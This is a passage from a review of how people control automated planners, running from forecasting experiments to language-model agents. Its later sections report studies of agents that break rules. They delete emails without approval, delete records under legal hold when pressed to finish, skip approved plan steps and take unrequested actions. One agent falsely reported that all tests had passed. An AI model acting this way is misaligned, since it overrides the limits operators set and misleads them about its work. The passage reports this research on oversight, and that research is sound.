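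A company can also find out which overrides to allow by blocking some and comparing the results. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this with prices for 32,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the business risk, they blocked only price changes that an algorithm predicted would do worse than others. Such a test can't show whether people's price changes help overall, only whether the algorithm is good at finding bad ones.

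### Managers against an algorithm in Peru

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment that compared the real outcomes of human and automated plans. It took place at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which had a backlog of legal cases against companies. In 2023, managers assigned 572 cases to 39 analysts, and an algorithm assigned 833 cases to another 56. The researchers placed analysts in the two groups at random.

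By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between analysts and cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the algorithm reduced completion by 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 10 points to almost no effect. A test that reshuffles the groups gives a p-value of 0.07. The managers probably did better, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers found no sign that fines from either group of cases were more likely to be overturned on appeal.

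The algorithm filled each analyst's list with as many cases as would fit in the time available. It estimated how long a case would take from its complexity, regardless of who would handle it. In the three-crew example, ignoring who does each job would hide the differences between plans. Each job takes five hours when averaged over the crews, so a planner using only these averages would estimate 15 hours for all six plans and have no basis for choosing among them. Their actual totals range from 10 to 23 hours.

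Managers seem to have used information the algorithm ignored. In their group, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case, compared with 3 points in the algorithm's group. The algorithm's assignments did almost as well as the managers' for simple cases, and its disadvantage came mainly from complex ones. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because the difference between simple and complex cases was only weakly significant, and not significant in another version of the analysis.

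Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to tacit knowledge, such as who writes well or copes with deadlines. But the agency's records included years of experience, so a programmer could have given the algorithm at least that information. Timing may also have mattered, because the agency ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts. It handed out the cases in August and September, so a manager who assigned cases later could know who the new staff were. The experiment also left managers with fewer analysts to plan for, so they may have planned more carefully than usual.

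The researchers also tested a gentler form of automation, in which the algorithm suggested completion dates for some cases and analysts could ignore them. Dates raised completion by about 4 percentage points overall. The benefit appeared mainly when managers had assigned the cases:

| Who assigned the cases | Effect of showing a date, comparing cases on the same analyst's list |
|---|---|
| Managers | 5.3 points more likely to finish on time |
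| Algorithm | 0.5 points more likely |

Analysts may have finished the cases with set dates by delaying the others, so part of the gain may have come from reordering work rather than doing more of it. Still, the results support letting managers match people to cases while the algorithm helps with the timetable. The experiment didn't test the obvious alternative of having the algorithm propose an assignment and a manager correct it.

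### What control costs in time and attention

The three-crew dispatcher saves two hours of crew time over ten days. If checking each day's plan takes 12 minutes, the dispatcher spends two hours on checks, so there is a net gain only if an hour of crew time is worth more than an hour of the dispatcher's. Few studies make this calculation. The Peruvian experiment, for instance, counts finished cases but not the hours managers spent assigning them.

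Giving operators more control does not always add to their work. In the experiment by Clare's group, operators who could change the planner's objective were about as busy as those who could not. On the Moon walks, however, choosing every waypoint took 80 seconds longer than choosing one and produced less efficient routes. Choosing every waypoint may still be worthwhile if the person will later have to change the route without help, but not if they only need the route.

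Taking work away from people doesn't necessarily free their attention either. Mitchell and colleagues measured spare attention by how quickly operators answered text messages. Operators using the passive and active versions answered faster than those using the manual one, but those using the super active version did not, even though the computer fired the weapons for them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest these operators had to work harder to keep track of events they no longer controlled.

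Most of the waiting time in those missions, 63% in the quieter one and 72% in the busier one, came from problems the operator had not noticed. Far less came from entering commands or dealing with another aircraft first. Faster controls would have done little to reduce the delay, and an alert that an aircraft was circling for no reason would probably have helped more.

### What changes as planners improve

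Better planners can make the same operator less useful. Suppose a fraction q of days involve a fact that the model lacks. As before, the dispatcher catches half of these, and needlessly changes a quarter of the plans on other days. Each catch saves six hours and each needless change costs two, so the average saving per day is

3q − 0.5(1 − q)

The table also shows a case where the missing fact is more serious and catching it saves 60 hours:

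| Days with a missing fact | Saving per day if a catch saves 6 hours | Saving per day if a catch saves 60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 5.60 |
| 10% | −0.15 | 2.55 |
| 5% | −0.33 | 1.03 |
| 1% | −0.47 | −0.20 |

The dispatcher improves the plans when the planner's model is missing something on one day in five. When the model is missing something on fewer than about one day in seven, the dispatcher's needless changes do more harm than the corrections do good, even though the dispatcher is as skilled as before. If the omissions are serious, checking remains worthwhile at lower rates, but as they become rarer still, the dispatcher eventually has to change fewer good plans. An organisation that upgrades its planner should therefore measure the effect of its operators' overrides again, because an old study may no longer apply.

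Faster computers will reduce the value of operator control more when operators help with the search than when they supply information missing from the model. The Peruvian algorithm's model did not include which analysts could handle a difficult case, and more computing power would not have fixed that. Managers could contribute this knowledge until someone added it to the model.

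## Does control make people trust a planner, and is that trust deserved?

A planner helps only if people use it, and having an operator check its plans helps only if the operator sometimes rejects one. Control may affect both use and rejection. Klau and colleagues wrote that people can better trust, justify and modify solutions they have helped to construct. Most of the relevant experiments used forecasts rather than plans, and in a forecast a person adjusts only a single number.

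### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is what a person believes about a planner, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, while reliance is how the person uses the planner's output. A dispatcher who doubts a plan may still rely on it because the crews leave in five minutes. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the planner's reliability in the case at hand.

The three-crew example shows why the difference matters. The planner's plan takes 10 hours if its model is correct and 18 if crew A has no licence for job 1. A dispatcher who rejects that plan uses the 12-hour one instead.

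| | Dispatcher accepts | Dispatcher rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Planner is right | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Planner is wrong | 18 hours | 12 hours |

How often dispatchers accept a planner's plans doesn't show whether their trust in it is calibrated. Suppose the planner is wrong on two days out of ten, and two dispatchers each accept eight of its plans. The first rejects the two bad plans and averages 10.4 hours a day. The second rejects two good plans, accepts both bad ones and averages 12 hours, no better than ignoring the planner.

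More trust can also lead to worse decisions. If a dispatcher can't tell good plans from bad ones, accepting all of them takes an average of 10 + 8r hours, where r is the share of days on which the planner is wrong. When r is above a quarter, the average is more than 12 hours, and an interface that leads this dispatcher to accept more plans does harm.

People do follow bad advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Incorrect support affected their judgments.

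*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) distinguishes tasks in which people decide case by case whether to rely on a system from tasks in which they must trust it as a whole or not at all. A dispatcher who reviews each day's plan decides case by case, but the best-known experiments on control mostly tested all-or-nothing tasks.

### Adjustable forecasts

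People often refuse to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could change its answers.

Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a standardised maths test from nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts to make its own predictions. The researchers told participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them a bonus for accuracy.

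The first study took place in a university laboratory with 288 people, and the second online with 816. Before making 20 forecasts, participants chose once whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on their own. The table gives the share who chose the model:

| What people could do to the model's forecasts | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
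| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

(Study 1 also had a group who saw every forecast and could use it however they liked, so they had no choice to make.)

The size of the permitted adjustment hardly mattered, and people didn't use all of it. Those who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5 on average, and those limited to 2 moved it by 1.3. In both studies, the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the group that couldn't, but only because more of their members used the model.

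The third study, with 818 people online, looked at what happens after people have used the model and seen its mistakes. In the first ten forecasts, half the participants had to use the model's answers unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. Those who could adjust were more satisfied, with or without a limit. Everyone then learned how large their errors had been and chose a method for ten more forecasts:

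| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjust the model by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.20 |
| Adjust the model freely | 20.25 |
| Ignore the model | 24.50 |

The difference between the first two rows was not significant. Of the people who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% now chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. Those who had been able to adjust it also had more confidence in the model relative to themselves, which was justified because the model forecast better than they did. However, the people who had used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had never seen how large their own errors would be.

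These figures allow a rough estimate of how much damage people can do before adjustability stops paying. With the shares from the second study and the errors from the third, a fixed model leads to an average error of

0.47 · 18.2 + 0.53 · 24.5 ≈ 21.5

If 71% of people use an adjustable model instead, their changes can add about 2.1 percentiles to its error before the average error returns to 21.5. People who adjusted freely had errors about 2.05 percentiles larger than the model's, which would cancel nearly all of the benefit. An employer who could require everyone to use the model as it is would get a lower average error, 18.2, though the staff would like it less.

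A tight limit makes sense in this task because the participants knew nothing that the model didn't. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that it may not help when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Operators are usually given control over a planner because they have such information. For example, a dispatcher who knows that crew A has no licence needs to take A off job 1 completely, so a small percentage adjustment wouldn't be enough.

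### Replications

Three later studies found the same effect in other settings. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021) asked 157 students to forecast share prices and let some of them adjust a computer's forecasts by up to €5, when the average price was €100. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) used hourly bicycle rentals and allowed adjustments of up to 50 bikes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) again used the students' maths scores, but their 292 participants chose between an algorithm and another person whose forecasts were equally accurate.

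| Study | Chose the algorithm when they couldn't adjust it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% |

The effect was smallest in the last study, perhaps because participants couldn't choose to rely on their own judgment alone. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test on two online platforms and confirmed the earlier findings only in part. They warn of problems with reproducibility. The effect is probably real, but its size seems to depend on the task and the participants.

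Adjusting a forecast is also an imperfect proxy for controlling a planner, because the person changes the answer after the algorithm has finished, whereas constraints, weights and seeds act before the planner returns anything. A few studies have looked at this earlier control, which Cheng and Chouldechova call process control.

Gubaydullina's group let some students choose how much weight the computer gave to market sentiment, one of its four inputs. Of these students, 58% chose the computer, compared with 44% of those with no influence, but the difference was not significant. Among students who could adjust the computer's output, 69% chose it. The group concludes that people want the final say over the result, but the gap between 58% and 69% could also easily be chance (p is about 0.25), so the experiment doesn't establish that one type of control works better than the other.

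Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were more willing to use a model if they had chosen the algorithm that trained it, but not if they had changed its input factors. Combining process control with the right to adjust the output worked no better than either alone. According to the review *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), people who can choose the forecasting model tend to be more satisfied and make fewer adjustments. They often avoid the worst model, though they don't always choose the best.

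### More confidence, less accuracy

Sele and Chugunova's experiment is the clearest case of control raising confidence without improving accuracy. Participants who could adjust the forecasts rated their confidence in them at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't. But the participants who could adjust the forecasts had a larger average error, 18.0 percentiles against 17.4.

Participants stepped in less where it would have helped most. They adjusted 64% of the more accurate forecasts but only 60% of the quarter with the largest errors, and they changed those by less, an average of 9.6 percentiles instead of 11.3. In the terms of the two-by-two table, they accepted 36% of the better forecasts and 40% of the worst ones. Someone with calibrated trust would have adjusted the worst forecasts more often and by more.

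The experiment shows that being able to intervene can make people feel surer of a result while they are making it worse. It doesn't show that operators can't spot a planner's mistakes, because these participants had the same facts as the algorithm, no special expertise and no feedback. An operator who has just heard that a road is closed is much better placed to spot one.

In the bicycle study, too, people on average failed to improve on a good model. The model's average error was about 80 bikes, compared with 100 for people who could change its forecasts freely and 128 for those who had to choose between a fixed model and their own forecasts. Still, 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had been able to see its predictions. An organisation would want to identify such people before deciding how much freedom to give everyone.

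### When correcting a system lowers trust

Control doesn't always raise trust. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) reports an experiment with a simulated system that found objects in images. In that experiment, people who gave feedback trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, whether or not its accuracy improved in response.

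The 2026 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues extends this experiment. Some participants corrected the boxes that the system had drawn around objects, while others only marked its answers right or wrong. Those who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and judged it less accurate. All groups thought it was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

The researchers then tried a more subjective task, in which the system sorted texts by topic and participants edited the list of words that best identified each topic. Editing the list did not affect trust. This time everyone thought the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed the same.

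The contrast may arise because redrawing a box forces a person to dwell on a definite mistake, while editing a list of words feels more like expressing a preference. Planning involves both. A dispatcher who keeps removing A from a job A isn't licensed to do is correcting mistakes, and may come to distrust the planner even on days when it is right. A dispatcher who asks for more equal working hours is stating a preference and has less reason to think the planner has failed. If the same correction comes up every week, entering the missing fact once would fix the plan and spare the dispatcher a weekly reminder of the fault.

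### Why might control raise acceptance?

People may accept a result because they feel it is partly their own work. This can't fully explain the choices in the first two studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, because participants committed to the model before adjusting anything and were, at most, looking forward to influencing the forecasts. A feeling of authorship could still explain why people in the third study were more satisfied afterwards. Researchers could test this by letting one operator help build a plan, then showing the identical plan to a second operator as computer-generated. If both had explored the same alternatives beforehand, a difference in acceptance would point to authorship.

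Another possibility is that people learn how the algorithm works by trying things out. Bohlen's group tested a weak version of this idea by showing half the participants graphs of how each factor, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's forecast. Of those who then had to choose, 64% of the people who had seen the graphs and 60% of the others chose the model, a difference that wasn't significant. But participants saw the graphs only before the task and couldn't experiment with them. On the simulated Moon walks, people who chose every waypoint understood the problem better, though nobody measured whether they trusted the planner more. Using a control doesn't guarantee understanding, since participants in Singh and colleagues' study often got plans that differed from what they had expected.

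People might also trust the result more because they have improved it. In the forecasting experiments, participants mostly hadn't improved the forecasts, although they may have expected to. Planning could be different, because operators often know something relevant: the instructions in Singh's study raised the expected scores by about 10%. An experiment could test this by varying whether operators have a fact missing from the model and whether they have a control that can use it. If acceptance rose only among operators with both, the most likely explanation would be that they had improved the plan.

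The last possible explanation is an illusion of control. Adjusting each forecast by up to 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by at most 2, yet this option attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10 did. They seem to have cared about having some control, but not much about how large it was. This is consistent with an illusion of control but doesn't prove one, because the control was real and participants knew its limit.

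People apparently like to keep some say over advice from other people as well as from algorithms. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of an algorithm's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

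### Better designs with less control

If people prefer to be in charge, they might dislike even good results from a system that takes charge. Chan, Dudley and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, tested this with 40 novice designers. Their task was to set up a virtual hand for touching targets quickly and accurately in virtual reality, including some targets beyond the reach of a real arm. Four settings controlled how the virtual hand followed the real one and how the controller vibrated.

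Half the designers moved sliders and tested whatever they liked for up to an hour. The other half worked through 40 designs that an optimiser proposed one at a time. The optimiser used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the designs tested so far and uses it to choose the next one, sometimes a promising design and sometimes an unfamiliar one. The designers in this second group then picked three of the designs with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

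| | Designer led | Optimiser led |
|---|---|---|
| Average overshoot past the target | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average time to touch a target | 1.12 seconds | 1.19 seconds |
| Time spent designing | 52 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Mental demand (higher is harder) | 14.9 | 8.4 |

The optimiser's designs were significantly more accurate, but the difference in speed was not significant. Designers who led the process tried far more designs, 271 on average, but covered a smaller part of the solution space. Several said they had spent most of their time fine-tuning. The optimiser group felt much less in control of the process and felt less ownership of the result. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their designs and equally confident that those designs were the best possible, so confidence matched neither the quality of the design nor the sense of control.

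Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from practice. Each formal test involved touching 36 targets, so the optimiser group touched 1,440 during the design stage. The other group averaged about 450 in formal tests, plus some informal tries. The researchers then tested each final design with the person who had chosen it. A fairer comparison would have had new people try both sets of designs.

The designers' complaints are also relevant to planners. One wanted a smaller gap between the vibration and the touch but had no way to tell the optimiser. Others were confused when a new proposal was worse than the last, because they didn't know the optimiser was deliberately exploring. Two did not feel responsible for the outcome, and said "the AI took the lead and should take the responsibility."

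Chan and colleagues conclude that such an optimiser can support novices where agency isn't critical. That condition would exclude many operators, who have to defend a plan to others and answer for it if it fails. They propose letting designers give the optimiser partial ideas, or having it make suggestions in the background while the designer leads. Both would be closer to the controls planners already offer, but they tested neither in the experiment.

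### Controls that do nothing

If a little control is enough to win people over, a designer might be tempted to offer a placebo control, an input that has little or no effect on the result although the user believes otherwise. Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest studying placebo controls as a way to reduce algorithm aversion without letting people make the forecasts worse.

The limited evidence gives little reason to think that placebo control increases trust. In their experiment with boxes around objects, Honeycutt and colleagues led some participants to believe that the system was learning from their feedback when it wasn't. This belief had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate they thought the system was. The test differs somewhat from placebo control over a plan, because participants were correcting mistakes and not choosing an outcome. The paper also cites research on human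 teams, in which people trusted decisions more if the team considered their input and less if it ignored them. A placebo could therefore lose more trust than it gains once people find out that it has no effect.

In planning, a placebo can also lead someone to skip a necessary check. Suppose the dispatcher locks crew A to job 2 because A has no licence for job 1, but the lock does nothing and the planner returns the 10-hour plan with A on job 1. The dispatcher will stop trusting the locks if they notice, but otherwise they may approve a plan that can't work, because they relied on the lock for a check they would have known to make without it.

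Placebo controls discard a person's useful corrections along with the harmful ones. The best argument for them is that people would get better results if they used a good algorithm and left it alone, which was mostly true in the maths-score experiments. But that holds only if the person has nothing to add, and a designer can't know that in advance for every plan.

An organisation especially shouldn't give operators placebo controls, which only appear to work, if it holds them responsible for the plans. Sele and Chugunova discuss European Union rules that call for human involvement in important automated decisions, including Article 22 of its data protection regulation and Article 14 of its AI Act, which was then a draft. Lawmakers want a person involved to keep someone accountable, provide legal safeguards or check quality. A placebo control defeats all of these purposes because it lets the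 organisation blame someone who had no power to prevent the mistake.

A weak control is different if the operator knows how weak it is. Dietvorst's participants knew they could move each forecast by only 2 percentiles, and most accepted the model with that limit.

Even a working control can accidentally act as a placebo. The plan stays the same if a soft constraint has too small a penalty, or if the dispatcher locks something the best plan already contains. The planner has violated the dispatcher's instruction in the first case and satisfied it in the second. The interface should show which happened, so that a dispatcher who meant the soft constraint as a strict rule can make it a hard constraint before approving the plan.

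## Do the controls work when a language model writes the plan?

A conventional planner may violate a soft constraint if the penalty is too small, but a language model may violate even a hard one, because it receives the constraint as a written instruction and can still produce a plan that breaks it. Many language models now also carry out their plans, for example by editing files or booking flights. A model connected to software that gives it tools for this is called an agent, and its operator has to control its actions as well as its plan.

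### A constraint in words

Suppose the dispatcher adds "crew A does not do job 1". A solver that works correctly searches only the remaining plans, so it can't return one with A on job 1. A language model reads the instruction along with the table of hours and the rest of the conversation, then writes a plan a few characters at a time. The instruction makes a plan with A on job 1 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

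Locks have the same weakness. A solver treats a locked assignment as a constant, but a language model may rewrite the whole plan when it revises one part, and it can reword or omit a locked step.

Small error rates add up when a plan has many requirements. If a model meets each of 20 requirements 97% of the time, independently, it meets all 20 only 54% of the time. In *TREK* (2026), a test of travel planning, the best model, GPT-5.6, produced a fully feasible itinerary for 46.2% of 533 solvable tasks. Its plans were free of invented facts on 94.9% of tasks and physically possible on 86.3%, but they met all the traveller's needs on only 50.7%. Some of those needs were implicit, so the model may have failed to infer some requirements and failed to obey others.

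### Rules that fade during long tasks

An agent's conversation grows with every action because each tool adds its results. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm that reaches an obstacle only after the conversation has grown to tens of thousands of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The rule about the obstacle is near the beginning of the conversation, and models use early text less reliably as a conversation grows.

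Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured this effect in 103 scenarios. In one, a user tells an agent to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent does so. After many harmless exchanges, the user asks it to resume clearing the inbox, and it starts deleting without approval. The table shows how often agents finished the task but broke the rule in long conversations:

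| Model | Rule repeated with the new request | Rule only earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 0.6% | 9.5% |

In short conversations, GPT-5.5 broke the rule 1.0% of the time whether or not the user repeated it. Repeating important rules with each new request is an easy precaution, though it may be less necessary with newer models.

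Even a low rate matters if an agent has many chances to break a rule. If the probability is at least ε each time, however careful the agent has been so far, the probability of at least one violation in n chances is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 1% and 100 chances, that is 63%.

Language models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements as a conversation gets longer. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on formatting rules during a simulated debugging session. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it always included a required incident number. Not every model had this problem, as Gemma 4 31B followed both rules almost perfectly. The difference matters for planning because many of an operator's limits are prohibitions,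 and a plan that contains everything the operator asked for can still include something they ruled out.

*SEQUOR* (2026) found that models followed even a single constraint less accurately as conversations grew longer, and that accuracy fell much further when users added several constraints over time. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) points out that a model can recall a constraint correctly and still break it. Asking the agent to repeat a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the rule.

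Software developers often keep standing instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared these files with 6,541 changes that agents made to 268 real projects. Agents obeyed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others almost never. An overall rate would therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a particular rule.

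### When the agent cannot finish within the rules

If hard constraints conflict, a solver can report that no plan exists. A language model can do this too, and GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests in *TREK*. But an agent that is already working on a task may break a rule to finish it.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule. In one, an agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, but deleting everything it was allowed to delete did not free enough space. The only way to finish was to delete records under a legal hold. The researchers varied how hard they pushed the agent to finish and what a scripted user said along the way. The table gives the results for three open-weights models, meaning models that anyone can download:

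| Pressure to finish | User | Runs that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 38.9% |
| Extra | None | 68.8% |
| Extra | Says "I trust you. Keep going" | 65.3% |
| Extra | Asks why the agent is confident in its last action | 41.7% |

A commercial model never broke a rule under ordinary pressure, but did so in 27.1% of runs under extra pressure. The user who asked for reasons never mentioned safety or the rule, so asking seems to help even when the operator hasn't noticed a problem. In a separate test on three models with no user present, telling the agent to write down the basis for each decision reduced violations from 51.4% to 35.4%. This takes less of the operator's time than questioning the agent, but one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, didn't improve.

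An operator can also write conflicting rules by accident, as Dhuri (2026) did in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*. Dhuri gave four coding agents a page of rules. One rule required them to add idempotency keys, a safeguard against processing the same request twice. Another required them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks didn't ask for the keys.

Agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and a DeepSeek model followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Codex CLI, running GPT-6.1 Sol, added the safeguard, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests had passed, when it had passed the tests it wrote itself but failed more than half of the hidden ones.

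### Checking, solving and enforcing

The dispatcher can keep crew A off job 1 more reliably by adding ordinary software at one or more points:

1. **After the model writes a plan,** a program checks whether A is on job 1. If so, it returns the plan to the model with the specific error.
2. **During the search,** the model only translates the request, and a solver chooses the assignments.
3. **Before each action,** the dispatch software refuses any command that would send A to job 1, whatever the plan says.

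*Trip+* (2026), another test of travel planning, shows how the first method can work. It checks each type of hard constraint with a separate program and calculates the share of these constraints that a plan satisfies. That share is useful for comparing models, but an operator needs the list of failures, because a plan that meets nine of ten hard constraints is still infeasible. The model may fail again on its next attempt, so the software needs a limit on retries.

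When a solver chooses the plan, the language model can't break a constraint at that step, though it may still mistranslate the request. The robot system in *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* applies the same idea to movement. It stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation, and its tools plan and verify a route before the arm moves, so the length of the conversation doesn't affect the check.

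The third method also covers actions that weren't in the plan. Shen and colleagues built a guard that stores each safety rule with the situations it applies to, and repeats the rule to the agent when a related task comes up. Before each action, a program checks the stored rules and can block the action or first carry out a missing step, such as asking for approval. In their tests, GPT-5.5 with this guard never finished a task by breaking a rule. But a language model extracts the rules and decides when they apply, so the program can't enforce a rule the model missed.

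Dhuri put a simpler gate in front of a test service. Agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of 90 steps, and the gate blocked all of them. Without the gate, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Those runs used a different instruction file, so the two results aren't cleanly comparable, but they do show that agents sometimes attempt forbidden requests.

Permissions are a common form of this control. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, 2026) tested how often agents did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. The rate was 5.4% to 27.7% with Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which had permissive settings, and 0.2% to 4.5% with OpenHands, which asks before continuing. These programs differ in other ways too, so permissions may not explain the whole gap.

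Written limits still helped. Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when Qu removed the statement of what it was authorised to do.

Blocking an action doesn't repair the plan. If the dispatch software stops crew A from going to job 1, nobody does job 1 until someone makes a new plan. It is better to catch the error before the crews leave and keep the block as a last safeguard.

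### Editing and approving plans in coding agents

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the existing code, proposes changes and waits for approval. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user can edit the plan in a text editor before approving it. In the approval menu, the user also chooses whether to review every edit or use an automatic mode, in which a classifier helps decide what the agent may do. The handbook warns that this mode does not guarantee safety.

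The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) lets users approve a plan or send it back with feedback. If a test fails or something else unexpected happens later, the agent can write a new plan. A user who approved the first plan hasn't necessarily agreed to the second, so *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) recommends asking for approval again when a plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change.

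Research systems allow more detailed changes. Felder and colleagues describe Cocoa, in which a person and an agent divide the steps of a shared plan and revise it as they work. AMBIPOM, the system in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), lets people comment on selected parts of a plan or change its overall structure.

People may not change a plan even when they can. Felder and colleagues cite a study of HULA, a system that asks engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans it generated.

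For their own experiment, Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, which shows a plan's assumptions and main decisions and lets users comment on each. Sixteen people, mostly developers, each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with an ordinary plan mode. Half of them used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5, and half used Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
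| Rounds of revision, all 16 sessions | 21 | 21 |
| Requests about tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Average time reviewing and revising | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |

Participants didn't question or change anything in the plan in seven of the 32 sessions. Across the sessions, participants rarely rewrote plans themselves. With Waypoint, they left 56 comments and made only two direct edits.

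The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 plans. Every resulting program passed every test of the required features, and so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to show whether reviewing a plan improves the software, and they didn't cover the user interface. One program passed even though the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile work.

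### After the operator approves

Felder and colleagues also found that agents followed 31 of the 33 requests participants added to plans with Waypoint, but only 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode. The requests differed between the two groups, so Waypoint may not explain the whole gap. But Waypoint also instructed agents to record evidence that they had met each criterion, which may have made steps harder to skip.

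Six of the seven requests that agents didn't follow in the ordinary mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages. One participant asked the agent to finish by comparing the program with every requirement. The agent put this in the plan but never did it. Another participant wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan included a shared component to handle the change. The agent built the component, used it in one place and changed the others individually.

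An agent can do this because an approved plan is usually just more text for the model to read. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied the effect in 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four older models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan for fixing a bug had four phases:

1. Find the relevant code.
2. Write a test that reproduces the bug.
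3. Change the code.
4. Test the change.

They measured the share of phases the agent carried out (C), the share it did in the right order (O), and how far it kept to the plan's phases without adding others (F). The overall score is the geometric mean

(C · O · F)^(1/3)

An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has skipped both phases that involve testing, but it still scores 0.63 (C = 0.5, O = 0.5, F = 1). An operator therefore needs to know which steps are missing as well as the score.

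All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without a plan, though most often skipped writing a test to reproduce the bug. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put that phase after the code change, Devstral-small often kept to the original order. That order may well have been better, since reproducing a bug first helps to locate it. But an operator who had locked the new order for a good reason would have got the wrong sequence.

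Leaving a phase out of the plan often hurt performance more than giving no plan at all. DeepSeek-R1's performance dropped especially sharply, partly because it began to write commands in a format that the software couldn't run. Repeating the full plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

Following a plan more closely doesn't always improve the result. In *The Default Trap* (2026), supplied plans strongly influenced what agents looked up first in retail and airline tasks. But success rates changed by −6.7 to +5.1 percentage points compared with no plan, and none of those changes was clearly different from zero.

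### When editing makes a good plan worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the most direct test of whether people improve an agent's plans. The researchers recruited 248 people online and gave each six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so its error rates are mainly of historical interest.

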